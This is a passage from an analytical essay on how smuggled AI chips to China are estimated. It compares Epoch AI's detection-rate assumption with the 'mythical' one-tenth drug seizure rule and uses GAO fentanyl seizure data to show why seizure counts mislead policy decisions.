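Peter Reuter, an economist who studies illegal markets, returned to the subject in *The (Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984) and found official figures on addicts and drug sales just as weak. He explained that they lasted because many people had an interest in keeping the numbers high and nobody had one in making them accurate.

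The rule that authorities seize a tenth of all drugs is a number of this kind. People repeat it without saying who measured it, when, or for which drug. It also fails Singer's check. Governments reported seizing about 2,400 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, so the rule implies traffic of 24,000 tonnes, almost six times the UN's estimate of production. Even the lowest corrected figure for seizures, about 1,300 tonnes of pure cocaine, implies traffic of more than three times that estimate. The production estimate may be wrong, but probably not by that much.

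In 2017, the Coast Guard removed 8.2% of the logged flow at sea, which is close to a tenth. The one-tenth rule may therefore be a fair guess for one stage of one route but badly wrong for the whole journey.

### Does the 25% for chips escape the criticism?

Epoch AI's detection rate is better than the one-tenth rule because its researchers state where the rate came from, give a range, admit that they "have to guess" at such parameters, and conclude that they cannot choose confidently between 10% and 80% on the evidence.

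Their resale estimate also works somewhat like Singer's check. It gives some reason to reject a detection rate as low as 5%, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 60%.

Reuter's point about interests applies only in part. Politicians who want tighter controls and reporters who want a story gain from a high estimate of smuggling, but Nvidia gains from a low one and has the resources to challenge a bad estimate. So far it has denied a rough figure without publishing an estimate of its own.

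Still, the 25% is based on studies of other crimes, and readers cannot easily check it because Epoch AI's note does not name those studies. It is an informed guess, which is better than a mythical number, but it could become one if people repeat the median without the range. Something similar may already have happened to the total, since Fernholz attributes a figure of two million chips to Epoch AI.

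Some claims about scale don't require a multiplier for undetected cases. According to the Straits Times, US officials believe the trade is worth billions of dollars. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations alone total about $4.2 billion using Epoch AI's values. If the allegations are true, they are enough to support the officials' claim.

### What each mistake does to decisions

An agency that treats the known cases as the whole problem will conclude too early that it has solved it. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the list, so closing both routes would look like a nearly complete success. But if the true total is 660,000 H100e, the two cases account for about 31% of it after the discount for inaccurate reports. The mistake also affects licensing. Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to pause and review its licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast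 Asia, arguing that the department could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial stake.

A fixed multiplier also hides improvements in detection. If analysts assume that agencies always detect a tenth of cases, an agency that doubles its detections through better work will appear to face twice as much smuggling. Legislators might mistake this for a real increase and tighten the rules, or conclude that enforcement is hopeless.

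Often a decision does not need the multiplier. Suppose a tracking programme would halve smuggling on the scale of 2024 and 2025, and the government will pay up to $500 for each H100e it keeps out of China. At a detection rate of 80%, the total is about 190,000 and the programme stops 95,000. At 10%, the total is about 1.5 million and it stops 750,000. A programme costing less than about $47.5 million is therefore worth funding at either rate.

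| Cost of the programme | Cost per H100e at 80% detection | Cost per H100e at 10% detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $210 | $27 | Worth buying either way |
| $100 million | $1,050 | $133 | Depends on the detection rate |
| $500 million | $5,300 | $670 | Not worth buying either way |

Only in the middle row would it make sense to spend money on measuring the detection rate first.

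Agencies can also avoid estimating the total by judging themselves on what they seize, but seizures are an unreliable measure of success. GAO's *Illicit Fentanyl* (2025) reports four years of DHS-led seizures of fentanyl and its precursors.

| Fiscal year | Fentanyl seized (pounds) | Precursors seized at ports (pounds) | Number of precursor seizures at ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,900 | 2,300 | 40 |
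| 2022 | 18,600 | 600 | 20 |
| 2023 | 38,700 | 44,900 | 40 |
| 2024 | 29,200 | 6,100 | 30 |

Fentanyl seizures doubled in 2023, then fell by a quarter in 2024. Customs officials say special operations that began in March 2023 contributed to the higher totals. Like any change in seizures, the fall could reflect a change in smuggling, in detection, or in both.

The precursor figures depend on a few large loads, as the chip list does. Officers made about 40 seizures in 2021 and again in 2023, but the total weight was 20 times greater in 2023. The table also leaves out seizures where DHS only assisted another agency. Two of those, in 2021, weighed about 114,300 pounds each and together made up 70% of all the precursor weight that DHS seized or helped to seize in four years. A manager with a target in pounds would have met it in 2021 because of those two loads, whatever happened to the rest of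 the traffic.

GAO found that DHS had no performance goals or measures tied to its strategic goals for fighting fentanyl trafficking. DHS had also not set up a legally required programme to collect data and measure how well its efforts worked. It had given that job to Customs and Border Protection, which could not see the data and measures that other parts of the department held. DHS agreed to fix these problems.
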